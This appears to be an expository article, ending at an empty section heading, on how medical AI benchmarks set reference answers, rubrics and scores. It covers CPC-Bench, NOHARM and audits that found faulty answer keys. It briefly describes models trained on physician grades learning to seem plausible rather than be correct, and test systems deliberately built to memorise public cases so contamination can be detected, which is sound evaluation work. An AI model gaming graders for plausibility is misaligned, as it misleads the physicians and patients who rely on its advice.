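# Expert-built medical benchmarks for AI models that outperform the physicians grading them

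## What a medical benchmark consists of and where the grader's knowledge limits it

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of clinical tasks used to test AI models, today mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design as a combination of tasks, reference answers (the answers that count as correct) and a procedure for verifying a model's replies, which together produce a score. In an expert-built benchmark, physicians usually choose the cases, decide the reference answers and write the scoring rules, and they often grade the replies too. This works well while the physicians know more than the models. But on several written tests of diagnosis and management (the choice of tests and treatment), models now score higher than physicians who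 take the same test. A physician grading such a model may mark a correct reply as wrong, or give a high grade to a reply because they missed a mistake in it.

The 2025 *NEJM AI* editorial "Humanity's Next Medical Exam" was an early statement of this problem, and the evidence for it has grown since. A supplementary table in the 2026 *Nature Medicine* comment "Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence" lists eight studies comparing physicians with models, and the model scored higher in all eight. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians scored 74% and the model 92%. On one set of management cases, physicians scored 34% and the model 89%. On 76 real emergency cases, a model found the exact or a very close diagnosis at triage 67% of the time. The table lists 55% for physicians on these cases, which is the score of the better of the two who took part. The other scored 50%, according to the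 *Hindustan Times* article "Will AI diagnose your next disease?" The table includes the caveat that most of the studies use simulated or neatly structured cases, and that their results do not establish that the models are safe or effective in real patient care.

### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented benchmark case, a 41-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began suddenly an hour ago and has since moved into his back. His electrocardiogram looks like that of a heart attack. His notes also record a split uvula and his father's sudden death at 45. The man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, which can block a vessel to the heart and so look like a heart attack. Clot-dissolving drugs, which help in many heart attacks, can kill him.

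A medical benchmark starts with a case, which a physician takes from a hospital record or a published report, or makes up, and edits into about a page of text. Whoever edits a real case knows how it turned out and tends to keep the details that point to that outcome. A reader who is told about a split uvula therefore has an easier job than the doctor who had to look into the man's throat to find it. However, a review described in the Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care used real patient data.

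The next part is the reference answer, which in this case has two sources. The man has a confirmed diagnosis, meaning that evidence outside the graders' opinion established it. A CT scan showed the tear, and a surgeon then saw it. A scan can't determine how far to lower his blood pressure while he waits for the operation, so the benchmark's makers use a panel, a group of experts whose combined judgments form the reference answer. If the panelists disagree, a further review, called adjudication, decides the answer.

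The makers then write a rubric for this one case, listing criteria and the points for each. Suppose a reply earns five points for naming aortic dissection as the leading diagnosis, four for recommending an immediate CT scan of the aorta, and three for recommending drugs that slow the heart and lower the blood pressure. It loses eight for recommending a clot-dissolving drug before the scan. This negative criterion penalises an error of commission, which is a harmful recommendation. Leaving out the scan would be an error of omission, which is a failure to recommend something the patient needs.

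A grader, either a physician or a second language model (a model judge), scores each reply against the rubric. A reply that names the dissection and orders the scan but omits the blood pressure gets nine of the twelve available points, or 75%. If it also recommended the clot-dissolving drug, it would get only one point.

To compare the 75% with human performance, researchers give the same case to physicians, who might average 60%. There is no agreement on who these comparison physicians should be. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the choices: average physicians or expert ones, generalists or subspecialists. The comparison physicians are usually not the graders, so a model that outscores them has not been shown to outperform the graders, who may be more senior and who have the reference answer in front of them as they grade.

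The last part of a benchmark is the score, an average over many cases, which depends on the scoring rule more than a reader could tell from a single percentage. Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of clinicopathologic conferences, published teaching cases in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis before the answer is revealed. The model solved 42% of the cases when a correct diagnosis anywhere in its list of ten earned credit, but only 12% when the correct diagnosis had to be first.

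### From examination questions to open-ended answers

The first widely used benchmarks took their questions from medical licensing examinations and needed no human grader. The medical AI researcher Qiao Jin points out that because such questions have a fixed set of options, anyone can compute a model's accuracy without clinical experts. In that format, the chest-pain case would end with four or five possible diagnoses, including aortic dissection, and a program would check the model's choice against the answer key. A physician's knowledge is needed only once, when someone writes the key. If the key contains a mistake, correcting it fixes every score that depends on it.

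Part of the reason for abandoning the format is that models now answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores can no longer be used to rank them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compared four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, with no significant difference between any two.

The other reason, which would hold even if the scores were lower, is that examinations differ from practice. Alaa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that licensing examinations test the baseline knowledge a person needs before being allowed to practise, and bear little resemblance to practice itself. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that multiple-choice questions do not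 indicate how even human doctors perform. In the chest-pain case, the emergency doctor has no list of options that includes the right diagnosis, and the hard part is to think of the aorta at all when the electrocardiogram points to the heart.

Researchers began to ask models for free-text replies. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria for grading the replies. These are closer to what a patient or a colleague would read, but someone has to judge each reply, and each may contain claims that the benchmark's creators never considered. Physicians also sometimes score the same reply differently. In the data that Buckley and colleagues assembled, physicians who scored the same replies with the same rubric agreed 95% of the time on one set of management cases and 67% of the time on a set of diagnostic cases with a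 19-point rubric.

A detailed rubric makes the result depend less on the grader. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models of different ability grade 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, with one correct answer and one convincing but false answer in each pair. With a single generic rubric, the graders varied a good deal in how well they told the two apart. Rubrics that spelled out the expected facts narrowed the gap between graders. The facts themselves mattered, since removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the rate at which the correct answer beat the false one on the hardest pairs from 0.79 to 0.66, counting a tie as half a win. Physicians may behave differently from these models, but a physician who lacks the relevant facts would probably also benefit from having them in the rubric.

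A rubric helps the grader only with what its author anticipated. A reply to the chest-pain case could meet all three positive criteria, recommend the blood-pressure drug at ten times the safe dose, and still score twelve out of twelve, unless the grader notices the dose and has a way to deduct points for it.

### Producing an answer and checking one

A person can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced. To diagnose the chest-pain case, a physician has to think of dissection among dozens of possible causes when the electrocardiogram suggests another, but needs only the scan to check the diagnosis. Many problems are easier to check than to solve, which is the main reason to hope that people can keep testing models that know more than they do.

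How widely this hope applies depends on what evidence is available and how soon. In a commentary on AI in biomedicine, Reis-Filho and Chang place software at one end of a range, since a program can run and fail millions of times at little cost. They put protein design close by because it has fast laboratory tests and five decades of known structures. Clinical medicine is at the other end, where it may take years to learn whether an answer was right. The wait also varies widely within medicine. A CT scan gives a result within the hour, while the benefit of a preventive drug may take a decade to show.

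Omissions are an exception to the rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Every sentence of a reply can be correct while the one instruction the patient needed is missing, and nothing in the text shows that it was left out. A grader will notice only if they think of the instruction themselves or the rubric includes it. Checking a reply for completeness therefore largely means working out the answer again.

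### What a score means in four situations

The value of a grade depends on how the grader's knowledge compares with the answer, and there are four possibilities. They apply to single claims more than to whole benchmarks, and one long reply to the chest-pain case could contain all four.

Sometimes the grader could have written the answer, as with the advice to scan the aorta at once, which most emergency physicians would give. In these cases the grades are accurate, apart from slips of attention, and the score measures how often the model does what a competent physician would do. It cannot measure more than that, because a model that knows far more than the grader gets the same full marks as one that knows exactly as much.

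Suppose the reply goes on to connect the split uvula, the patient's age and the father's early death, and suggests Loeys-Dietz syndrome, a rare inherited disorder in which arteries tear at a young age. Few emergency physicians would have thought of the syndrome, but with a reference work and ten minutes one of them can establish that the features fit, and a genetic test in the patient's record would show whether the diagnosis is right. The score can then measure correctness above the grader's own level, provided that graders do this checking. A grader with forty replies to get through may mark an unfamiliar diagnosis as far-fetched, and the published score won't show whether graders checked, so it matters how much time they had and whether they could look things up.

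The same reply might advise the surgeon to replace the whole arch of the aorta in one operation instead of only the torn section, because the syndrome makes later tears likely. An emergency physician cannot check that claim unaided. A heart surgeon could judge it better, but surgeons may also disagree about the choice, and nobody can observe how this patient would have fared with the other operation. The grader must still enter a number, which will mostly reflect how well the model argued and how closely its advice matched what the grader already believed. A high grade is then evidence that physicians find the advice plausible, and a low grade is hardly more informative, because a correct departure from usual practice can look like a dangerous one. Developers also reuse benchmark labels and rubric scores as rewards in training, and a model trained on such grades learns to be plausible. Research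 on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems that outperform them at a task, aims to help graders check such claims.

Finally, the grader may hold a wrong reference answer. If the record of the chest-pain case had stopped after the first hour, the panel might have agreed on a heart attack, with only the electrocardiogram to go on. A model that named the dissection would then lose points, and a model that advised the clot-dissolving drug would gain them. Because the score measures agreement with a wrong answer, it can rank a better model below a worse one. A grader who cannot check an answer may realize this and say so, but a grader with a wrong reference answer has no doubts, and several graders who share that answer will agree closely with each other.

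Wrong reference answers are common enough to change published results. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models compute medical risk scores from patients' notes, and found that at least 27% of the reference answers in its test set were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. If all of those are faulty, a flawless model could match the reference answer on at most 73% of the items. Three physicians then calculated 50 of the scores themselves, mostly without seeing the original answers or the audit's new ones. They agreed with the original answers in 20% of cases and with the new ones in 74%. The 50 came from the items where the two sets of answers differed most, so the 20% does not describe the benchmark as a whole. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new answers than against the original ones. That gain is somewhat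 uncertain, because repeated runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the new answers, and language models may share mistakes.

*ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, did no better in its own audit. A single emergency physician, with no second reviewer, checked 241 items and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. When the automatic scoring wrongly failed a reply, the reference answer was the cause 63% of the time.

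Software played a large part in producing the reference answers of both benchmarks, so neither audit measures how often reference answers that physicians set themselves are wrong. Both audits also relied on physicians to recognise the faults, so any mistake that those physicians shared would have gone undetected.

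## Cases with a diagnosis confirmed independently of the graders

A benchmark depends less on its physicians' opinions if its cases have a confirmed diagnosis. In a chest-pain case, for example, the grader only has to decide whether "acute dissection of the ascending aorta" in the model's reply means the same disease as "aortic dissection" in the record. A medical student can do this for most diagnoses, including many that the student's teachers would have missed. Because a scan or an operation has already confirmed the diagnosis, the grader doesn't need to be able to make it, and scores can keep rising after models overtake physicians.

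Matching a reply to the confirmed diagnosis still takes some judgment. A reply may name the right disease without its cause, or the right family of diseases but not the specific one. In Buckley and colleagues' data, pairs of physicians scored the same lists of diagnoses against the confirmed one on a scale from 0 to 5. Their scores were within a point of each other 92% of the time for clinicopathologic conferences (CPCs) and 88% of the time for emergency cases. The language model that these researchers trained to grade like physicians once gave full marks to three common explanations for a racing heart, when the patient had an abnormal passage between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, left by an earlier heart procedure.

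Some simple algebra shows how much harm such errors do. Let *a* be the share of cases that a model diagnoses correctly, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct diagnosis, and *f* the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. Then:

reported score = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

The reported gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). Suppose the grader rejects 14% of correct diagnoses and accepts 14% of incorrect ones, so that *s* is 0.86 and *f* is 0.14. Models that are right in 90% and 80% of cases will then score 78.8% and 71.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.2, but the better model stays ahead. This holds only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. If the better model uses rarer and more exact disease names that the grader fails to recognise, its *s* is lower and it can lose its lead.

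### What can go wrong with each kind of confirmation

Pathology, the examination of tissue, is the strongest of the common sources because it looks at the disease itself rather than its effects. But a needle can miss the tumour, and the pathologist who reads the slide is another expert who can be mistaken. Doctors also take tissue only when they suspect disease, so cases confirmed by pathology leave out people whose disease nobody suspected. Tissue also doesn't show whether a disease would ever have caused harm. Some cancers that breast screening finds would never have caused symptoms or death, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives published estimates of this overdiagnosis ranging from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

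Genetic testing is almost as reliable. Laboratories read genes accurately, but it is harder to establish that a particular variant explains the illness. That conclusion depends on how many other patients researchers have seen with the same variant, and it can change as they see more. In the chest-pain case, a well-known Loeys-Dietz variant would nearly confirm the diagnosis, while a variant that no one had reported before would leave some doubt. A patient can also carry a harmful variant and be ill from something else.

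Follow-up confirms a diagnosis by tracking what happens to the patient after the test. It is often the only source of confirmation for people with a negative test, since surgeons do not take tissue from a breast that looks healthy. *Diagnostic Performance and Geographic Variation in Mammography Services*, an audit from southern Jordan, used tissue to confirm cancer in 33 patients and documented clinical follow-up to classify the remaining women. If follow-up is too short, people with slowly developing disease are counted as healthy. Patients also move away, treatment can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the diagnosis, and a disease that began after the test may be counted as one the test missed.

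The discharge diagnosis is the weakest confirmation, because it is what the hospital's doctors believed when the patient left. It may rest on a scan or only on the patient's improvement. If the hospital was wrong, a model that gives the correct diagnosis will be marked wrong. Databases often store the diagnosis as a billing code, which loses more information. Eiz AlDin and Wu (2026) point out in *MIMIC-RD* that these codes undercount rare diseases, since many of the codes have no direct counterpart in Orphanet, a comprehensive database of rare diseases. They built their benchmark by linking the wording of hospital notes to Orphanet instead.

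### CPC-Bench

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. After the expert's discussion, each one reports the further tests and the final diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions made from 7,102 of these conferences and the journal's picture quizzes. The questions are divided into ten tasks, and the standard for a correct answer differs a good deal between them.

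| Task | What the model produces | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Ten ranked diagnoses from the opening text | The final diagnosis |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | The same, after each of up to five stages of the illness | The final diagnosis |
| Information omission | The same, with normal findings removed | The final diagnosis |
| Visual differential diagnosis | The same, from images and tables alone | The final diagnosis |
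| Testing plan | The next tests or treatment | The tests that the hospital did |
| Clinical reasoning | Evidence for and against each diagnosis | The evidence that the expert gave |
| Literature search | A source for a medical claim | The source that the article cited |
| Question-answering | A choice among five options | A key that a language model wrote from the article |
| Visual question-answering | A choice among five options about an image | A key that a language model wrote from the caption |
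| Image Challenge | A choice among five options about an image, usually with a short history | The journal's answer |

Four of the ten tasks use the final diagnosis, and they draw on 377 conferences from January 2015 to February 2025 (356 for the task that uses only images and tables). More than 38,000 of the 47,648 questions come from two other tasks, for which a language model wrote the answer keys. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 questions from each of these two tasks and found one invalid question in each sample, plus two trivial ones about images. The 377 cases therefore matter far more than the 7,102 for testing a model above the physicians' own level.

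Physicians did not set the diagnoses in these cases. Ten physicians, five senior internists and five in training, annotated about 100 case reports, with 20 reports per physician and two physicians per report. They divided each story into events, such as the patient's months at home before admission, and marked which words described symptoms, tests or treatment. For each test they recorded whether the result was abnormal or explicitly normal. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check a procedure for annotating all the cases with OpenAI's o3-mini. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply contains the final diagnosis, and its judgments matched physicians' on 86% of 1,467 lists of diagnoses.

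Buckley, Conci and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks directly measures how well a model reasons over or summarises a very long record, and that none uses the structured data of an electronic record. Several tasks lack a large group of comparison physicians. Internists did most of the annotating, and specialists might have divided and labelled the cases differently. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included some of the conferences, and that the cases are highly curated and weighted towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones.

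### The test on undiagnosed patients

Buckley, Conci and colleagues also tried harder cases, from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US National Institutes of Health study of patients whose illness remains unexplained after extensive investigation. The patients' doctors write a summary letter at referral, before anyone knows the diagnosis, so hindsight cannot shape the letter as it shapes a teaching case. The researchers gave 72 of these letters to Dr. CaBot, a system that combines a language model (here GPT-5.4) with examples of expert discussions and a tool for searching medical literature. A genetic counsellor compared each reply with the network's diagnosis and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague.

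The network had diagnosed 26 of the 72 patients through its own clinical or research evaluation. For the other 46, its specialists had only suggested a diagnosis from the medical records, without fully evaluating the patient. The last column below covers a separate selection of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis.

| | All 72 | 26 diagnosed by full evaluation | 46 with a suggested diagnosis | 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis |
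|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category of disease | 50 (69.4%) | 16 (61.5%) | 34 (73.9%) | 10 (38.5%) |
| Specific diagnosis or gene named | 46 (63.9%) | 13 (50.0%) | 33 (71.7%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Correct top pick | 35 (48.6%) | 14 (53.8%) by category, 12 (46.2%) by specific diagnosis | 21 (45.7%) | 6 (23.1%) |

Only the 26 fully evaluated patients have a confirmed diagnosis. For the other 46, the score measures whether the model agreed with the network's specialists. CaBot named the specific diagnosis more often among these 46 patients (71.7%) than among the 26 (50.0%), perhaps because their cases were easier, or because the model and the specialists drew the same conclusion from similar information. The overall top-pick rate of 48.6% also seems to mix two standards. Its 35 cases equal the 21 unconfirmed cases plus the 14 confirmed cases in which only the category had to be right. Using the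 stricter count of 12 confirmed cases, the total would be 33 of 72, or 45.8%.

CaBot's top pick was correct for 48.6% of all the letters, but for only 23.1% of those that did not mention the diagnosis. The referring doctor may list the eventual diagnosis among the possibilities, and the model then only has to pick it out. If the 26 letters are all those that leave the diagnosis out, CaBot's top pick was correct in 29 of the other 46, or 63%. The overall rate therefore combines two different skills, choosing a listed diagnosis and thinking of an unlisted one.

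The 23.1% is based on six successes in 26 letters, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 42%. The patients in these letters are not the same group as the 26 who were fully evaluated, so some of the six correct picks may match a suggested diagnosis rather than a confirmed one. A correct first guess for even one in five such patients could still be valuable, since their own doctors had failed to find the answer. But the researchers report no scores for physicians who read the same letters, so the result does not show that CaBot did better than a specialist would have.

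### Clues, memory and guesswork

A confirmed diagnosis guarantees that the reference answer is sound, but a model can match that answer without working it out from the evidence.

An edited case can reveal the answer through the tests it lists as well as the details its editor kept. If the chest-pain record lists a CT scan of the aorta, the reader learns that a doctor was already considering the aorta, whatever the scan showed. Normal findings can also be clues, because a phrase such as "no swollen lymph nodes" appears only when someone has looked for them. In CPC-Bench, removing the normal findings lowered the share of correct top diagnoses by only about 2–3% on average, so they weren't a large source of help. But the abnormal findings, which the same editors selected, stayed in the cases.

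A stricter check uses the dates in a patient's record. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) gives a model the notes of successive visits and tests whether it ranks the final diagnosis highly before the notes first record a clinician's suspicion of it. Up to that point, no doctor is known to have chosen tests with the disease in mind. Another remedy is to use ordinary hospital notes instead of tidy case reports. Eiz AlDin and Wu did this for 145 patients with rare diseases, and current models performed poorly. The lack of curation probably explains part of this result, but linking the wording of notes to a disease database can also produce faulty reference answers.

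A model may also have memorized a case from its training data. The journal publishes the answer to every conference, and most developers do not disclose their training data. Buckley, Conci and colleagues compared scores on conferences from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found them similar, which is indirect evidence against memorization.

Keeping some of a benchmark's cases private allows a more direct test of whether models have already seen the public ones. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 cases based on written consultations between doctors, each with ten altered versions. The team published 30% of the benchmark and kept 70% private, then deliberately built two systems that cheat. One was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with the public cases and their expert recommendations in its instructions. The other was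 MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, which they trained until it had memorised the public cases. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public part and clearly lower on the private part. None of the models under evaluation showed this pattern, and across models the scores on the two parts were closely correlated (0.95).

The test shows what complete memorisation looks like, so it is good evidence against the crudest form of cheating. A model that had been trained on a few of the public cases, or had learned their general style, would show a much smaller gap between public and private cases. With only about 30 public base cases, a small gap is hard to tell from chance. CPCs cannot have a private set because any subscriber can read them. The best protection is to use only CPCs published after a model's training data ended.

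Buckley and colleagues took that precaution in their experiment with short openings, which used 50 conferences published from 2025 onward. They added about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time to the opening shown to GPT-5. A typical case presentation has about 1,080 words. With the first 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 scored 12% with its first diagnosis, 14% with its first three and 42% with a list of ten.

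One opening revealed only that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted to the hospital. GPT-5's first choice was a form of brain inflammation in which the immune system attacks a receptor in the brain, often because of an ovarian tumour. The confirmed diagnosis was that inflammation together with a germ-cell tumour. Since the opening included no symptoms, the model must have relied on which diseases tend to appear in case reports about young women. That approach is sensible for a teaching series but would work poorly in an ordinary emergency department. Other openings contained a real clue. One described a 53-year-old man with a failing heart and a bulge at its tip, and the model's second choice, a parasitic infection called Chagas disease, was correct.

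The researchers suggest that models match a few details of age and symptoms to a typical case. A smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern with somewhat more text, so the effect is not limited to GPT-5. Scoring rules that reward more than the diagnosis were even easier to satisfy. On four other diagnostic cases with a detailed rubric, GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the available points within 50 tokens, although in three of those cases the confirmed diagnosis was not among the three diagnoses it listed.

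A benchmark can account for guesswork by reporting a model's score on the opening lines of a case beside its score on the whole case, since the difference shows how much the model gained from the evidence. In CPC-Bench, after the first event, the newer model o3 included the final diagnosis somewhere in its list in 27% of cases, and the older GPT-4o did so in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 points and GPT-4o only 15. Most of the difference between them at that point therefore came from how they used new information, which a single score at the end of a case would not show. Crediting only the first diagnosis also helps, because guesswork then adds much less to the score.

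### When follow-up overturns the reference answer

Long-term follow-up can show that a model's supposed error was an early warning. The clearest evidence comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs). In the classic study, from 2019, a team at the Mayo Clinic trained a model to recognise a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, from an ECG alone. The reference test was an ultrasound of the heart, which measures the ejection fraction, the share of the chamber's blood pumped out with each beat. People with a positive ECG result but no weakness on ultrasound counted as false positives. The Mayo Clinic reported that they were four times as likely to develop a weak ventricle later as people with a negative result. Paul Friedman, a co-author of the study, said the model was "presumably" picking up very early changes.

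Part of the model's apparent error came from the definition of disease. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, only 35% of the people the model flagged had an ejection fraction below 35%, the study's cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, 63.4% of them counted as ill, although the ultrasound images and the model's answers were the same.

Later work supports the finding. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, followed patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system that often accompanies a weak ventricle. Of the model's false positives, 38% later developed a weak ventricle, against 8.5% of the patients it had correctly cleared. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular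 Systolic Dysfunction*, tested the same model on 40,713 adults at a health-check centre. It flagged 29 people correctly and 348 incorrectly, but only 57 of the 348 had an entirely normal ultrasound. Of the 16 patients with a confirmed weak ventricle who had an older ECG on file, 12 had already scored high on it. Some of the researchers in both studies work for the company that makes the model.

A later diagnosis does not prove that the disease was present at the time of the test. The model may have detected a weakness too slight for ultrasound, or it may have recognised people at high risk whose hearts were still healthy. A fourfold risk fits both explanations. Breast imaging can separate them somewhat better, because a model marks a location as well as giving a score. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, two AI models had marked the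 site of a later cancer on some images taken four years before the diagnosis. Radiologists who reviewed these images classed 89% of them as negative or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. Something already visible in the tissue would explain a mark in the right spot better than a general tendency to cancer would.

Some false alarms are not followed by a cancer diagnosis. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined women whose images were in the top 5% for risk but who still had no cancer after two further screening rounds. Models also miss disease that follow-up reveals. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI had given its highest risk score to 17 of the 46 cancers found after a negative screening, and a low score to 19.

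Benchmark makers should therefore keep the score of a disputed answer open to revision. They can save the model's original reply and score it again later. They need to follow patients the model cleared as closely as those it flagged, because doctors who know a patient was flagged will order more tests and find more disease. The 38% in Lee and colleagues' study is meaningful only in comparison with the 8.5%.

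### What a confirmed diagnosis leaves open

A confirmed diagnosis establishes what the patient had, but doctors often have to decide what to do before anyone knows. Suppose a second man arrives with the same sudden chest pain and electrocardiogram, but his scan shows a healthy aorta and he turns out to have strained a muscle. A reply that diagnosed a muscle strain and advised sending him home without a scan would match the confirmed diagnosis, but it would be reckless, because nobody could have ruled out a torn aorta without the scan. The right degree of urgency depends on how likely and how dangerous each possibility was at the time, which one patient's outcome cannot establish.

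Choosing tests and treatments raises a similar difficulty, as in the testing-plan task of CPC-Bench. A plan earns two points if it includes all the tests that the hospital did, and one point if it differs but would have helped to find the diagnosis. A model that would reach the diagnosis with fewer tests can therefore score half as much as one that orders all of the hospital's tests. The hospital's doctors chose tests that led to the right diagnosis, but those tests were not necessarily the best choice.

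Advice to patients is even harder to confirm in a laboratory. The man with Loeys-Dietz syndrome may have children who should have a genetic test, but no laboratory result can show how soon to raise this with a frightened patient about to have surgery. For the management questions in NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the benefit and harm of each possible action, so the reference answer again depends on expert opinion.

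## Reference answers set by expert panels

No test can confirm the answer to most questions about patient management, such as how far to lower the blood pressure of a man with a torn aorta. Trials compare treatments across groups of patients, but they rarely cover the exact mix of age, illnesses and drugs in a benchmark case. Benchmark designers therefore ask a panel of experts to set the reference answer.

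How a benchmark's developers combine experts' opinions can matter as much as which experts they ask. Suppose five cardiologists are choosing a blood pressure target for a man. Three would bring the upper reading below 120, and two would bring it below 100 because they suspect an inherited weakness of his arteries.

With a majority vote, the reference answer is 120. Voting is easy to organize because the panelists never have to meet, and it prevents any one person from dominating. But it discards the two dissenters' votes and reasons, even if they are the only panelists who have treated such patients. A model that answers 100 then scores zero, the same as a model that answers 180.

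Suppose two members of a five-person panel disagree with the other three. If the panel talks until it reaches consensus, the two can explain their reasoning, and the other three may realize that they missed something. They may also just defer to the most senior or most stubborn person in the room. The final record shows five experts in agreement either way, so a careful designer records each person's answer before the discussion starts.

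In adjudication, another expert, usually a more senior one, resolves the disagreement. This saves time because the adjudicator sees only the disputed items, but the reference answers to the hardest questions may then depend on one person. Physicians write, review and adjudicate the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical chat tasks listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

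An adjudicator can also find out what physicians disagreed about. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) categorizes the comments physicians made when judging errors in medical answers. In one group of 32 passages with an error, 62% had a comment about clarity and only 31% had one about medical information other than numbers. Physicians may therefore agree about the medicine but disagree about what counts as an error, and a vote count does not distinguish this from a medical disagreement.

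The last option is to keep the full range of the panel's opinions. If the panel splits three to two, for example, the benchmark's makers record the split and give some credit for either answer. This is fairer to a model that gives a reasonable minority answer, but an answer that nobody on the panel gave still gets no credit.

### NOHARM step by step

In NOHARM, the benchmark of written consultations between doctors, the panel rates many possible actions instead of agreeing on one best plan. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a question about a patient. Three physicians sampled these and chose 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. They then changed incidental facts, such as exact ages and laboratory values, so that nobody could recognise the patient.

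Specialists from different institutions reviewed each case, and all of them had to approve both the case and its recommendations. In 61% of cases, they made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. The added details make the cases somewhat tidier than the original messages, which may have raised the scores of both models and physicians. The benchmark includes ten cases in each of ten specialties.

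The team then asked eight language models for good and bad actions that a reply might recommend in each case and got 17,278 suggestions. Merging near-duplicates left 4,249 actions, about 42 per case, and a physician checked that each was plausible.

A panel of 29 physicians then produced 12,747 ratings. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing each other's ratings. Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, used to judge whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm, with the World Health Organization's definitions for grading how serious a harm is.

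| Rating | What it means | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out could cause severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain or evenly balanced | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it could cause severe harm | 24 |

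An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. If one of them disagreed, it drops to moderate.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's reply was to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker one, was to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

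The researchers report that the experts' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that the highest and lowest of the three ratings were no more than two points apart. Three random ratings would meet that standard 19% of the time, so chance does not explain the agreement. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also count as concordant, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. Three experts who agreed only that an action was appropriate, and picked its severity at random, would always be concordant. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the panel agreed on which actions help and which harm, but weak evidence that it agreed on how much they matter. By a stricter measure, the three ratings were identical or nearly so in 84% of cases, as when two raters chose 8 and the third chose 9.

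The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that a reply includes, and precision is the share of its rated recommendations that are appropriate. Both use the weights in the table, and the final score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has one appropriate action rated 9 (weight 24), one rated 8 (weight 8) and two rated 7 (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 34. One reply includes the action rated 9 and one of those rated 7, but also recommends something rated 3 (weight 1). Its recall is 25/34, or 74%, its precision is 25/26, or 96%, and its score is 83%. A second reply includes every appropriate action except the one rated 9 and makes no bad recommendations. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 10/34, or 29%, and its score is 45%.

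The weights therefore have a large effect, but they are not based on measurements of harm. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the models hardly changed when they tried nearby values, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the scores.

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, somewhat more than the worst model's rate. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so 37% of cases must have had at least one action that all three raters thought it severely harmful to omit.

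More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these were probably actions that the reply implied but didn't state, since the model judge often counted such actions as missing. Many others involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor answering a colleague may regard as the colleague's job. The rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice to the letter and did nothing else, not how often patients were injured.

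### When specialists judge a generalist's task

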